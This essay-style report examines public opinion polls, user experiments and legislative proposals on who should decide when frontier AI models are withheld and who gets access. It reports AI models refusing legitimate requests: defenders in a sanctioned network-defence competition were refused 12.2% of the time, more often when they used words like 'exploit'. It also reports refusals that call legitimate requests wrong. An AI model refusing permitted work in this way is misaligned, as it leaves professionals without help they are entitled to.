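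### Support for safety rules

*The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey by the AI Policy Institute, has the most detailed questions. The institute surveyed 1,007 likely US voters on June 10 and 11, just after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and required them to choose between pairs of policies.

| First option | Second option | Chose first | Chose second | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
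| Mandatory safety standards | No regulation of AI systems | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Mandatory safety standards | Temporary ban on more powerful AI | 66% | 21% | 13% |
| Temporary ban on more powerful AI | No regulation of AI systems | 63% | 17% | 20% |
| Required government review before release | Voluntary review | 65% | 22% | 13% |
| More focus on safety review | More focus on AI opportunity | 69% | 19% | 12% |

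One question in the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) included the options "mandatory safety standards", under which developers would have to build in guardrails against extreme risks such as help with making bioweapons, and "no regulation", under which users would bear all responsibility for illegal activity. The institute says that it paired each option with its strongest objection, but the full wording mentions no drawback to the guardrails, such as a higher price or a refused request. On three other proposals, the institute gave the opponents' arguments, and support ranged from 59% to 71%. The wording therefore affects the size of the majority, but most respondents still support the proposals when they see objections.

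Among voters aged 18 to 34, 50% preferred required review to voluntary review, compared with 65% of all voters. The respondents came from opt-in online panels, and the stated margin of error of 4.2 points doesn't cover any bias from who chooses to join.

A week later, while Fable 5 was offline because of the US government's order, the survey company Verasight asked 1,690 US adults about three possible regulations. In its *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), 89% supported making companies publish the results of safety tests on their most powerful systems, 89% supported review by independent evaluators before deployment, and 81% supported letting the federal government block the release of a system "if it is found to pose a risk". Support hardly differed by party. According to Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026), 83% of Democrats and 80% of Republicans supported the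 power to block a release.

Verasight's published results for these items show no "not sure" answers, while 12% to 20% of the AI Policy Institute's respondents were unsure about the choices in the table, so some of Verasight's 81% probably had no firm view. The phrase "pose a risk" is also broad, since almost any capable model poses some risk. A respondent could want the government to block a model that helps terrorists make a virus but object if it blocked one that sometimes writes insecure code.

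Few respondents seem to have had the actual restriction in mind. When Verasight asked whether the government or Anthropic was better placed to judge the suspended model's safety, 56% said they weren't familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion.

*Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) reports a 2025 Gallup survey in which 80% of US adults wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI capabilities developed more slowly. Only 9% preferred the fastest possible development even if it meant reducing the rules, and 11% were unsure. Respondents weighed the rules against the country's rate of progress, not against limits on anything they personally use. The question also combined safety with data security, so someone who cares only about privacy could choose the rules without having any view on withholding a capability.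 Gallup did not ask which rules people wanted to keep.

Several of these sponsors have a stake in the answers. The AI Policy Institute describes its research as independent, but it wrote its own questions and publishes polling to inform policymakers. Verasight sells surveys and gains publicity from striking results. Gallup's partner, the Special Competitive Studies Project, promotes American competitiveness in technology, so it had no obvious reason to want support for slower development. Anthropic, whose products the rules would govern, ran its own survey of the US public in 2026 and reported that people want accountability from the companies building AI. Because these sponsors have different interests, slanted questions alone are unlikely to have produced the majority for safety rules, though the exact percentages are less certain.

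### Opinions among frequent AI users

People who use AI a lot mostly don't oppose regulation, even though they have more to lose from restrictions. The best evidence is the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), because the centre used a probability-based panel, which selects its members by random sampling instead of letting them sign up. Between June 16 and July 19, the centre asked 1,320 US adults whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI.

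Overall, 68% answered "too little". This was the answer of 63% of heavy users, who had used AI many times or almost every day in the past month, 70% of light users and 71% of non-users. The sample had only 483 heavy users and 253 non-users, so chance could explain the gap between those two groups. Heavy users were more likely than non-users to answer "about the right amount" (29% compared with 15%) and less likely to answer "too much" (6% compared with 13%).

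Other surveys suggest that frequent users share some of the public's worry about AI. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports an August poll in which 59% of Americans wanted strict regulation and 25% wanted minimal regulation to promote innovation. Half said they were worried about AI, as did about the same share of daily users.

The one clear difference between heavy AI users and the general public is over who should regulate AI. *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (Washington AI Network, 2026) reports that the heaviest users trusted an AI company's chief executive over their member of Congress on regulation, by 44% to 34%, while the public as a whole leaned towards Congress. The network released the poll on the day of a gala whose sponsors included Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and NVIDIA. The result doesn't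 contradict Annenberg's, because a person can think the government has done too little and still want the rules to come from people who build the technology.

Heavy use of AI is a poor measure of whether a restriction affects someone. A person who asks a chatbot for recipes and help with emails every day may never encounter a cybersecurity filter. The hospital engineer whose application for vetted access failed might use AI less often but mind the restriction much more. None of these polls reports separate results for people a developer has refused.

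### The question pollsters have not asked

The majority who favor safety rules could still disagree seriously about who should have access to AI capabilities. Suppose a poll counts two voters as supporters because both choose mandatory guardrails over no regulation. One thinks nobody outside a government laboratory should be able to get an AI model's help with dangerous viruses, while the other assumes hospitals and universities will keep full access. If a developer then gives the capability to 50 large companies, the first voter may object that it made any exceptions, and the second that it chose companies over hospitals and universities.

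The closest poll questions are about foreign adversaries. The AI Policy Institute found that 64% supported restricting the sharing of AI software and hardware with "China, Russia, and other adversary nations", and 16% opposed it. When asked to choose, 71% prioritised keeping powerful AI away from America's enemies, and 17% prioritised giving developers the freedom to innovate and bring benefits to the public. Few American voters would expect such a policy to exclude them, so their answers are little help in predicting what they would think if a bank got a model and their local hospital did not.

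A conjoint experiment by Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, comes closer in method. In December 2025, they asked 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States to choose between pairs of invented proposals. The proposals' features varied at random, so the researchers could estimate how much each one influenced the choice. These features were whether the proposal put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies did the regulating, and whether regulation was national or international.

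Putting safety first raised the probability that people would choose a proposal by 12 percentage points, about four times the effect of either of the other features. This means that people chose safety-first proposals about 56% of the time and innovation-first ones about 44% of the time. The preference is much milder than Gallup's 80% to 9%, partly because respondents were also weighing other features. It appeared in every country, although in China it was too weak to rule out chance.

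Lundgren and Tallberg did not vary who would receive a restricted capability, and no published survey or experiment appears to have done so. It is therefore unknown how much support for a restriction would fall if people learned that the developer's business partners were exempt, or how much it would recover if hospitals were exempt too. A similar conjoint experiment could begin to test this by adding recipients as a fourth feature.

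Existing polls indicate that most voters start out wanting safety rules. A developer that withholds a dangerous capability is therefore giving them roughly the outcome they prefer, and in the Swedish experiments, getting the preferred outcome mattered far more than the procedure.

Suspicion of the company's motives could still weaken public acceptance. Verasight found that only 9% of respondents thought AI companies' own proposals for regulating the industry were mainly meant to protect the public, while 43% thought they were mainly meant to benefit the companies by favouring established firms and blocking competition. People could easily interpret a restriction that gives a model to large corporate partners first in the same way. But the question was about proposals for regulation, and people may judge a company more kindly when it gives up sales by holding back its own product.

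### How people react to a refusal

*Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied refusals in more controlled conditions than polls allow. It compared five ways a chatbot can respond to a questionable request: refuse flatly, refuse with a reason, point the user to a safer topic, give a partial answer or comply in full. In this study, a partial answer gives general information but nothing specific enough to act on.

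The researchers recruited 480 people in the United States, who each rated eight replies. Before each reply, participants read a request and a motive to imagine having. For example, they might be asking for classic jokes, either to compile a light-hearted book or to find material that would offend people. They then saw a reply the researchers had prepared in advance and rated it on seven-point scales for qualities such as helpfulness and frustration.

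Participants liked full compliance best, even when they imagined having a malicious motive. They liked flat refusals least. Partial answers were the least resented form of refusal, and lowered favourable ratings less than half as much as flat refusals did. Giving a reason helped somewhat, especially with how transparent the chatbot seemed. Ratings depended most on whether the reply matched what participants had expected, and the imagined motive made almost no difference overall.

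This last finding is weaker evidence than it looks for announcing in advance which requests a developer will block, so that refusals surprise users less. Participants reported whether the reply matched their expectations after they had seen it, in the same questionnaire as their other ratings. Annoyance at a refusal may therefore have led some of them to say they hadn't expected it.

Partial answers can also mislead users, which the ratings would not show. Zheng and colleagues designed them to seem cooperative and not to say that the chatbot was refusing, so some participants may have minded less because they didn't notice that anything was missing. Nobody in the experiment had to use the answer. An engineer who received a vague reply about a flaw in her hospital's software might think it was complete and leave the flaw unpatched. A plain refusal would irritate her more, but she would know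 to look elsewhere.

In practice, refusals are often less tactful than any of these. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) classified the replies of 16 models, including GPT-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.6, to 200 harmful prompts. Most models usually justified a refusal by calling the request wrong, rather than by citing the developer's policy or their own limitations. That may suit harmful prompts, but if a filter mistakes a legitimate request for a harmful one, the same wording wrongly accuses the user. The study examined only the models' replies, so it doesn't show how much users mind.

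### Explanations and repeated refusals

People may react differently to repeated refusals at work than to a single refusal in an experiment. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, tested whether explanations still help when refusals are more frequent. Their 599 participants, from the United States, each read 18 questions and an AI system's replies. Depending on the group, the system refused none, two (11%) or four (22%) of the questions. The refusals came either with no explanation or with a short one saying that the system couldn't find enough relevant information or that it had found conflicting information.

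An explanation raised participants' satisfaction with refusals from 1.23 to a still low 1.91 on a scale from 1 to 5 when there were two refusals. When there were four, satisfaction rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, an increase small enough to be due to chance. Participants were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, although they recognised that the false answers were less accurate than the true ones.

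Their opinion of the system as a whole varied much less, with no significant difference between the groups whose system refused often, rarely or never. As with the Portuguese voters and their mayor, people seem to judge a decision separately from whoever or whatever made it. But four refusals in about 17 minutes, on general-knowledge questions whose answers the participants didn't need, are a weak test of how an engineer would feel about a tool that kept failing her at work.

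The refusals were also based on missing knowledge rather than danger, which limits how far the results apply to withheld capabilities. A user who reads that a system lacks the relevant information may be asking for an answer that doesn't exist, but one who reads that her request is too dangerous knows that the answer probably exists and that somebody has decided she can't have it. An explanation might help more in that case, because there is a substantial reason to give, or less, because the reason implies that she could be a criminal. We can't tell from Nahar and colleagues' experiment which effect is stronger.

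The effect of repetition seems more likely to carry over. People in the two-refusal group saw each explanation once, while those in the four-refusal group saw each one twice, and an informative sentence can look like boilerplate when it is repeated. Safety filters often attach the same notice to every blocked request. If repetition does make explanations less effective, they will work worst on the professionals who most need persuading and best on ordinary users, who seldom see them.

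Neither experiment measured compliance. Participants could not reword a request, open another company's chatbot or borrow a colleague's account.

### Professionals whose work resembles misuse

AI models refuse requests from security professionals often enough to matter. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined 2,390 requests that defenders made to AI models in a sanctioned network-defense competition. The models refused 291 of them, or 12.2%. The rate ranged from 6.6% for an open-source model to 19.5% for the most safety-focused one. The models refused 30.5% of requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of requests that meant the same but avoided such words.

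These rates are close to those in Nahar and colleagues' experiment. A defender using the open-source model would see even fewer refusals than the group for whom explanations helped. With the safety-focused model, she would see refusals at close to the rate where explanations stopped making a clear difference. She would also have a reason to switch between the models, since the safety-focused one refused three times as often. Whether switching helped would depend on the quality of the answers as well as the number of refusals.

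The competition data show how often models blocked legitimate work, but not what the defenders thought about it. They may have considered the refusals insulting, or a reasonable trade-off for keeping attackers out. Security professionals who have been blocked have the strongest reasons to evade a restriction, but no published survey appears to have asked them whether they then applied for vetted access, changed their wording or gave up, so claims about their opinions are mostly guesswork.

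### The retirement of GPT-4o

The best-documented reaction to losing an AI model concerns companionship and everyday work more than security. GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025, and most users lost access to GPT-4o. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) traces the dispute that followed. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and OpenAI soon restored the model as an option. In February 2026, the company retired it from ChatGPT after about two weeks' notice.

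When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, it was mainly retiring an old product, not withholding a dangerous capability, and it did not vet users to decide who could keep the model. But safety played some part. OpenAI said GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o at reducing unhealthy emotional reliance. In September 2025, it confirmed that ChatGPT could switch models during a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had selected. Fable 5's filter does something similar when it sends a cybersecurity question to a weaker model.

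Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 English-language posts from nine days in August 2025. About 27% expressed an emotional attachment to GPT-4o, and 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks. Some users objected to how OpenAI made the change as well as to losing the model. One wrote, "We paid for model choices, not a single forced funnel." Posts that complained more strongly about losing a choice were more likely to use the language of rights and consent.

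Lai concludes that taking away users' choice was a key reason individual grievances became a collective protest. The data fit that account but can't establish it. Both measures come from the wording of the same posts, and a person who complains that a company took away her choice is already close to saying that it violated her rights. The study also had no comparison group that lost GPT-4o after a vote or a long consultation. Such a group might have grieved just as much but expressed it in different terms.

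The posts show that the complaint exists, but they are very little evidence of how common it was. Lai's 1,482 posts came from only 381 accounts, an average of nearly four each. Wu collected 61,846 original posts from between August 2025 and March 2026 and found demands about how OpenAI should manage changes and retirements, as well as about access to the model. They all carried the hashtag #keep4o, however, so users who preferred GPT-5 or didn't care were unlikely to appear. *The GPT-4o Shock Emotional Attachment to AI Models* (2025) includes comments in Japanese as well as English, which suggests that the reaction was not confined to one language, but it doesn't show what share of users felt that way either.

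The dispute is even less informative about compliance, because users had little to evade. Once OpenAI had removed the model from ChatGPT, users could protest, leave or look for a lawful substitute. One person in Lai's sample wondered whether it was time to get used to Google's Gemini. OpenAI also continued to offer software developers a November 2024 version of GPT-4o, so a determined user with some technical skill could still use a model closely related to the one removed. Neither Lai nor Wu had a count of cancelled subscriptions, which would show how many people acted on their anger. Protest had brought the model back in August, so those who posted in February had good reason to try it again, whether or not they thought OpenAI had treated them unfairly.

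## Deciding who decides, and on what evidence

Most Americans in the polls above wanted rules for AI, but few thought AI companies proposed them mainly to protect the public. A company that withholds a model on its own judgement is therefore doing something popular, but many people doubt its motives. It could share the decision with a government, or leave it to a regulator or an independent body, but people have reasons to distrust each of those too. Whoever decides must also persuade people that the model is dangerous, which most people cannot check for themselves.

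### Whom the public would trust

In March and April 2025, the research organisation RAND asked 2,000 US adults how important it was that "a responsible entity" oversee the most capable AI systems. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports that 48% rated its importance at 10 out of 10, and 78% at 6 or higher. RAND then asked whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" such systems. The options were the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, "no oversight necessary" and "none of the above".

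"None of the above" was the most common answer. Sargent and colleagues interpret it as a lack of opinion, which is plausible because the list had no "don't know" option. People who distrusted every institution on the list would also have chosen it. Those without an opinion may come to accept any body that does the job well, while those who distrust all the institutions will probably want proof that someone can check the work of whichever body decides.

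Among those who chose one of the arrangements, more than half picked one of the two partnerships. Private firms and the US government each had moderate support. For each point higher that people rated the importance of oversight, their odds of choosing private firms over "none of the above" fell by about 9%, while their odds of choosing a multinational partnership rose by about 23%.

Six months later, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI, commissioned another survey of 2,000 US adults, reported in Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). Asked who should determine whether and how to develop AI that matches or exceeds human experts, respondents put international scientific organisations, national regulatory agencies and independent scientific organisations in the top three places, and technology companies fourth.

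The pollsters also tested respondents' knowledge of AI's current abilities. Technology companies were the top choice only among the 15% with the lowest scores. A developer should therefore not assume that people would trust it more if they understood AI better.

The surveys gave respondents different lists to choose from, so their rankings are hard to compare. RAND's list had no scientific organisations, which took two of the top three places in the other survey. Both surveys predate the restrictions of 2026, and neither asked who should decide which people get access to a withheld model.

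Who decides may have little effect on whether people accept a decision. In the Swedish experiments, it rarely mattered whether experts or elected representatives decided, and Lundgren and Tallberg found only a small preference between government and company regulation. The reactions to the Portuguese mayor suggest that who decides may matter more for trust and political support.

### The developer alone

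A developer knows its model better than anyone else and can withhold it the same day it finds a problem. Legislators are much slower. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) argued that AI could go from "an amusing toy" to something like a country of geniuses in the several years Congress can take to act. As Anthropic's chief executive, he has an interest in the question, but he also conceded that legislatures are often slow for good reasons, because governments have grave powers.

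OpenAI set the precedent in 2019 with its language model GPT-2. It released versions of the model in stages and shared it with selected partners, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence and security think tank RUSI. The company said this would give people time to assess each version before the next. Jack Clark, then its policy director, thought the technology could be used for disinformation or propaganda if it matured, perhaps within a year or two.

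Clark's warning was partly a forecast about later models. Testing GPT-2 could show its abilities, but not whether its successors would be dangerous. A developer acting alone can take precautions based on such a forecast, but a regulator that needs proof of imminent harm cannot. The drawback is that outsiders have to take the forecast largely on trust.

Commercial motives make that trust harder to give. Amodei called for slower AI development in September 2026, and in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with him that competition makes the risks worse. But Karpf pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public, and asked whether the industry should police itself. This objection applies even if Amodei is sincere, because an honest executive may still find it easier to see the danger in a rival's product, or in a release that would have lost money anyway.

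### The developer together with the government

A government can contribute intelligence about likely attackers, and its officials answer to elected politicians. President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), set out how the US government would work with developers. It gave agencies 60 days to create a classified process for measuring what AI models can do in cybersecurity. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic spying and protects sensitive government networks, decides which models count as "covered frontier models".

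A developer can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, and can work with officials to select those partners. Participation is voluntary. The Next Web reported that an earlier draft had proposed 90 days of mandatory testing, but the final order rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court against the government, so an organisation that officials left off the partner list couldn't use it to challenge its exclusion.

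Secrecy may help security, since a published threshold could show foreign governments which abilities worry American officials most. But it can also hide conflicts of interest. In *Cut Off*, Leicht argues that an intelligence agency that holds undisclosed software flaws would want to know which of them a new model can find, so that it could exploit them before anyone fixed them. Such an agency might favour a longer delay than defenders need. Leicht also expects a government that controls access to eventually use that control for political and strategic ends.

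The limited release of GPT-5.6, which came before the framework existed, showed how unclear a shared decision can be. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology asked OpenAI to restrict the launch. This was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability.

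Quartz (2026) reported that the model would go first to 20 partners and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told staff the government was approving access customer by customer. In its public statement, OpenAI said only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, reported that OpenAI supplied names and officials gave feedback.

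The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body within the US Commerce Department, then examined the model, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. OpenAI scheduled the public launch for July 9, thirteen days after the limited release. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quoted a source who said the administration had approved the launch, and a White House official who denied it. "No such permission is required or granted," the official said, adding that release decisions rested entirely with the companies.

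A company excluded from the preview should have complained to OpenAI if the official was right, or to the government if Altman was. Each could plausibly refer the company to the other. The critics quoted by Roytburg and Nolan warned that an informal system with no published criteria or appeal process would let officials discriminate between companies. The 13-day delay gave officials little time to do damage, but the same arrangement could do a lot more if it lasted for months.

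The government's reason for wanting a limit was not clear from OpenAI's published standard. The company had concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version, did not cross its threshold for critical cyber risk. It defended a phased release on the grounds that benchmarks can't capture every way people might use a model. That is a reasonable argument for caution, but it could justify almost any delay unless someone states what evidence would end the delay.

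Developers may be unable to resist an unreasonable government request. RUSI's commentary argues that each company negotiates with the government separately and that a close relationship with the government is commercially valuable. A developer might therefore agree to a limit it considers unnecessary and present that limit to users as a safety decision.

### A regulator acting under published law

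When the law is published, people can at least see who has the power to decide. RUSI's commentary contrasts the American order with Articles 91 and 92 of the EU's AI Act. These allow the AI Office to demand information and documents about general-purpose models, and to evaluate the models themselves, with independent experts if it wishes. The commentary accepts that governments may have good reasons to inspect models, but objects that the American threshold is classified, so nobody outside can see the criteria. It also asks whether 30 days is the minimum a cybersecurity review needs or "simply the period that proved negotiable".

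The comparison is slightly too favorable to the EU. Articles 91 and 92 concern the inspection of models, whereas the American order also covers the choice of early recipients, which is likely to cause more resentment. Publishing the power to inspect doesn't guarantee that the findings will be published. Developers are also reluctant to give the AI Office access because it is a regulator, so a body with clear legal powers may get less voluntary cooperation than an adviser would.

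Two proposals in the United States would write the power to block a model into law. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. Anthropic privately circulated a rival draft, which Politico published in October. The table draws on the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office for the FRONTIER Act. It draws on Stanciuc (2026), *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, and Hashim (2026), *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, for Anthropic's draft.

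| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who could block a model | The Secretary of Commerce | A federal court, at the Commerce Department's request |
| Legal test | Written finding of an imminent catastrophic risk | Foreseeable and imminent risk of a catastrophe |
| Who must prove what | The Secretary must justify the order if the developer asks for a hearing | The department must convince the court before any order |
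| Outside evaluators | Licensed by the Commerce Department | Self-certified, then registered with the department |

The two proposals define a catastrophe similarly, as about 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. They differ mainly in what happens while the facts are in dispute. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination, without warning the developer if the danger was too close to allow it. That order would expire after 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only by making a new finding. Under Anthropic's draft, the model would stay available until the government won in court.

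The FRONTIER Act would therefore stop a dangerous model faster, while Anthropic's draft would give more protection against a mistaken or politically motivated order. Hashim reports that the draft would require the court to decide "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to its developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objected that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

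Hashim thinks Anthropic's business interests shaped the draft, but also sees it as the work of a company that a "capricious" government had already targeted. Both could be true. Anthropic had lost the use of its best models in June through an order it considered unfair, and independent courts would protect other developers from similar orders too. But many people distrusted the protection because Anthropic wrote it and would benefit from it. After several days of criticism, the company said it would rewrite the part of the draft that overrides state laws. In November, Amodei (2026) set out further principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writing that safety depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold back a model when something looks wrong.

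A third proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, would give the power to Homeland Security instead. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) describes the bipartisan bill, which would let the department order companies to shut down or slow models that the government considered too dangerous. That test is looser than an imminent catastrophe, so it would make quick action easier, but it would also make it easier to suspect officials of acting for political reasons.

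Laws can also become outdated. The FRONTIER Act would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its summary says officials could raise that threshold but mentions no power to lower it. If developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing power, the law could miss some of those models until Congress amends it.

All three proposals are about stopping a model that its developer wants to use or release. The hospital engineer, by contrast, wants a model that its developer is withholding. A law that lets Commerce block a model would not by itself give her anywhere to challenge the developer's refusal.

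### An independent or international body

Scientific and international bodies did well in the surveys, presumably because people don't expect them to sell products or win elections. They would still need money and access to the models, and both usually come from the developers. Anthropic's draft would let a developer pay its evaluator as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, warned that without licensing, auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

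Under the FRONTIER Act, the largest developers would also hire their own evaluators, but the Commerce Department would license those evaluators, and Congress's auditors would report each year on their independence. Neither proposal would let evaluators block a model. They would have 72 hours to tell the government about an imminent danger, and the government would then decide what to do.

Access to the models is just as important. RUSI's commentary notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate access" without defining it. An evaluator who can only send prompts to the public version of a model may never see what it does without its filters. The result could look like independent confirmation even though the developer controlled what the evaluator could find.

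An international body would also face political obstacles. In RAND's survey, people more worried about Chinese leadership in AI were more likely to choose the US government or private firms. Support for a multinational partnership might shrink if voters learned that rival governments would help to run it. Setting up such a body would take time, and the commentary concedes that standards organisations move slowly. It suggests agreeing now on published criteria for when to start a review and who counts as a trusted partner, and developing formal standards later.

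These bodies could share responsibility for a restriction. The developer could withhold a model immediately, independent evaluators could test it within a fixed period, and a regulator could then confirm the restriction or require different terms. The developer's commercial motives would matter less because its decision would be temporary, and slow institutions would not have to act first. The arrangement would fail if the deadline passed and nothing happened, so the law would need to specify whether the restriction then ends or continues.

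### Proving danger to people who cannot test the model

When a company withholds a model, outsiders lack much of the evidence about it. After Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, some people dismissed the decision as a publicity stunt, according to RUSI's commentary. Their suspicion has some basis, because calling a model too dangerous to release also tells investors and customers that it is very capable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) acknowledged that Anthropic's warnings about AI had led to accusations of "hype" and "doomerism".

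Leicht argues that OpenAI's decision to restrict a similar model is evidence that Anthropic's restriction wasn't just marketing. It is some evidence, but a competitor could also copy a successful publicity campaign. Leicht's own account suggests another reason to restrict access, a shortage of computing power. Developers have repeatedly lacked the chips to serve all their customers, and a company that can't meet demand gives up less revenue by restricting access. Such a company could be right about the danger and still benefit from the restriction.

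How much an announcement should change a sceptic's mind depends on how likely the developer would be to make it if the model were harmless:

odds of danger afterwards = odds beforehand × *P*(announcement if dangerous) ÷ *P*(announcement if harmless).

Suppose a sceptic thinks there is a 50% chance that a model is dangerous. She expects a developer to announce a restriction for 90% of dangerous models and, because of the publicity, for 60% of harmless ones. The announcement multiplies her odds by 1.5, which raises her estimate to 60%.

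Suppose an outside tester also calls the model dangerous, and that this tester flags 90% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones. If the tester's mistakes are unrelated to the developer's motives, her odds that the model is dangerous rise by another factor of nine, bringing the probability to about 93%. But if the tester tends to agree with whoever pays, and would flag 60% of harmless models instead of 10%, the probability rises only to about 69%. The figures are invented, but they show why a test by someone with no stake in the result can be much more persuasive than a further assurance from the company.

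The Commerce Department's testing of GPT-5.6 was only partly an outside check. The testers did not work for OpenAI, but they belonged to the department whose Secretary had suspended Anthropic's models earlier that month. Someone who distrusted both the company and the administration had little reason to be reassured. Some information about the tests also reached the public through an unnamed source, which made the tests harder for other experts to judge.

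A good test also has to measure what the withheld model adds to what is already publicly available. The exploit code that Amazon researchers got from Fable 5 looked alarming until Anthropic found that much weaker models could produce it too. The FRONTIER Act counts help with weapons as a catastrophic risk only if the help is "not otherwise publicly available". Evaluators could apply the same principle by giving identical tasks to the withheld model and to the best models that anyone can download, then publishing the difference in success rates. This would show readers what the restriction was preventing without telling attackers anything about how to carry out the tasks.

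Even a well-designed test before release has limits. RUSI's commentary points out that results depend on the software tools around a model and that a benchmark score doesn't measure the model's value in a real operation. A model may fail a test but succeed later with better tools, or pass and still be of little use to criminals who lack the skill to direct it. Evaluators should therefore repeat their tests as tools and competing models improve, especially when a developer wants to keep an old restriction in place.

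### Whether giving reasons raises acceptance

People who can't examine the evidence can still read the reasons for a decision. *Does transparency generate legitimacy?* (de Fine Licht, Naurin and colleagues, 2011) used vignettes about decisions in schools to compare degrees of openness. When people could see the reasoning behind a decision, they were more willing to accept how representatives had made it. Representatives who decided behind closed doors could still significantly improve acceptance by carefully explaining their reasons afterwards.

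People who watched the whole decision process were more accepting than people who received a careful explanation afterwards, but only when the discussion they watched was respectful and rational. The finding is encouraging for a developer, which can't hold a public debate about how its model breaks into computer networks. It also suggests that publishing every email and meeting record might not help, particularly if they show executives arguing about revenue.

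*Policy Area as a Potential Moderator of Transparency Effects* (De Fine Licht, 2014) notes that earlier experiments had found that transparency could make people see political decisions as less legitimate, and proposes that the effect depends on the subject of the decision. A decision about a school is also easier to understand than one about software exploits, and participants had no reason to think that the explanation was a sales pitch. Like the Swedish experiments on procedure and outcome, these experiments did not measure actual compliance.

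A developer should probably publish its reasons anyway, because doing so has little downside and lets experts point out mistakes. Under the FRONTIER Act, each order blocking a model would have to include its basis, its restrictions and the conditions for lifting it. OpenAI and the government could have published the same information about GPT-5.6 in June, and named whoever had the final say over the partner list, without revealing any software flaws.

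## Choosing who gets access

When a developer or government withholds a model but lets some organisations use it, many applicants may be refused. If 4,000 qualified organisations apply for 1,000 places, 3,000 will be left out under any allocation rule. This limits how much a fair rule can increase acceptance, because outcomes mattered far more than procedures in the Swedish experiments. But the rule still determines whether the organisations left out are those that can easily wait or those with the strongest reasons to evade the restriction. It also affects how good an explanation they get for why others came first.

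In the spring of 2026, Anthropic chose which organisations got access, while OpenAI invited defenders to apply. By the autumn, the two programmes had become much more alike.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic opened Project Glasswing in April with about 50 organisations. The eleven outside partners it named were mostly large technology and security companies, but they included a bank and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Anthropic described the other 40 or so only as organisations that build or maintain critical software. It also subsidised participants' use of the model with up to $100 million in credits, an average of about $2 million each.

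In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries would join the project. Many worked in fields largely absent from the first group, such as power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it could use the model. The company estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

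That estimate was the closest thing Glasswing had to a published allocation rule. It favours whoever maintains widely used software. The hospital engineer's employer would fall far short of 100 million people, but it might still benefit if the company that makes its patient-records system got access and fixed the flaws. This would only help with software the hospital shares with other customers, because the records company wouldn't find out if the engineer had set up one of her own servers badly.

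Outsiders couldn't use the estimate to tell whether they qualified, because Anthropic made it privately and applied it only to "most" partners. According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access. Lobbying is a sensible response to an unpublished rule, and it favours organisations that already know someone at the company. Axios also pointed out that selective access lets Anthropic and OpenAI make money from their most powerful models as they consider going public.

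Journalists also complained about the secrecy. Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did* called the list of recipients "opaque", and Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026) described a "non-public process". A full list would tell thieves which networks to break into, which is a reasonable argument for hiding names but a much weaker one for hiding criteria. Anthropic could have published the tests it applied, and the number of organisations it considered and accepted in each industry, without identifying any of them.

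In April, Axios reported that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had no access to Mythos Preview, although the NSA, which spies on foreign networks, was already using it. This omission was especially hard for outsiders to understand because CISA defends civilian networks and helps protect American banks, power plants and other essential services.

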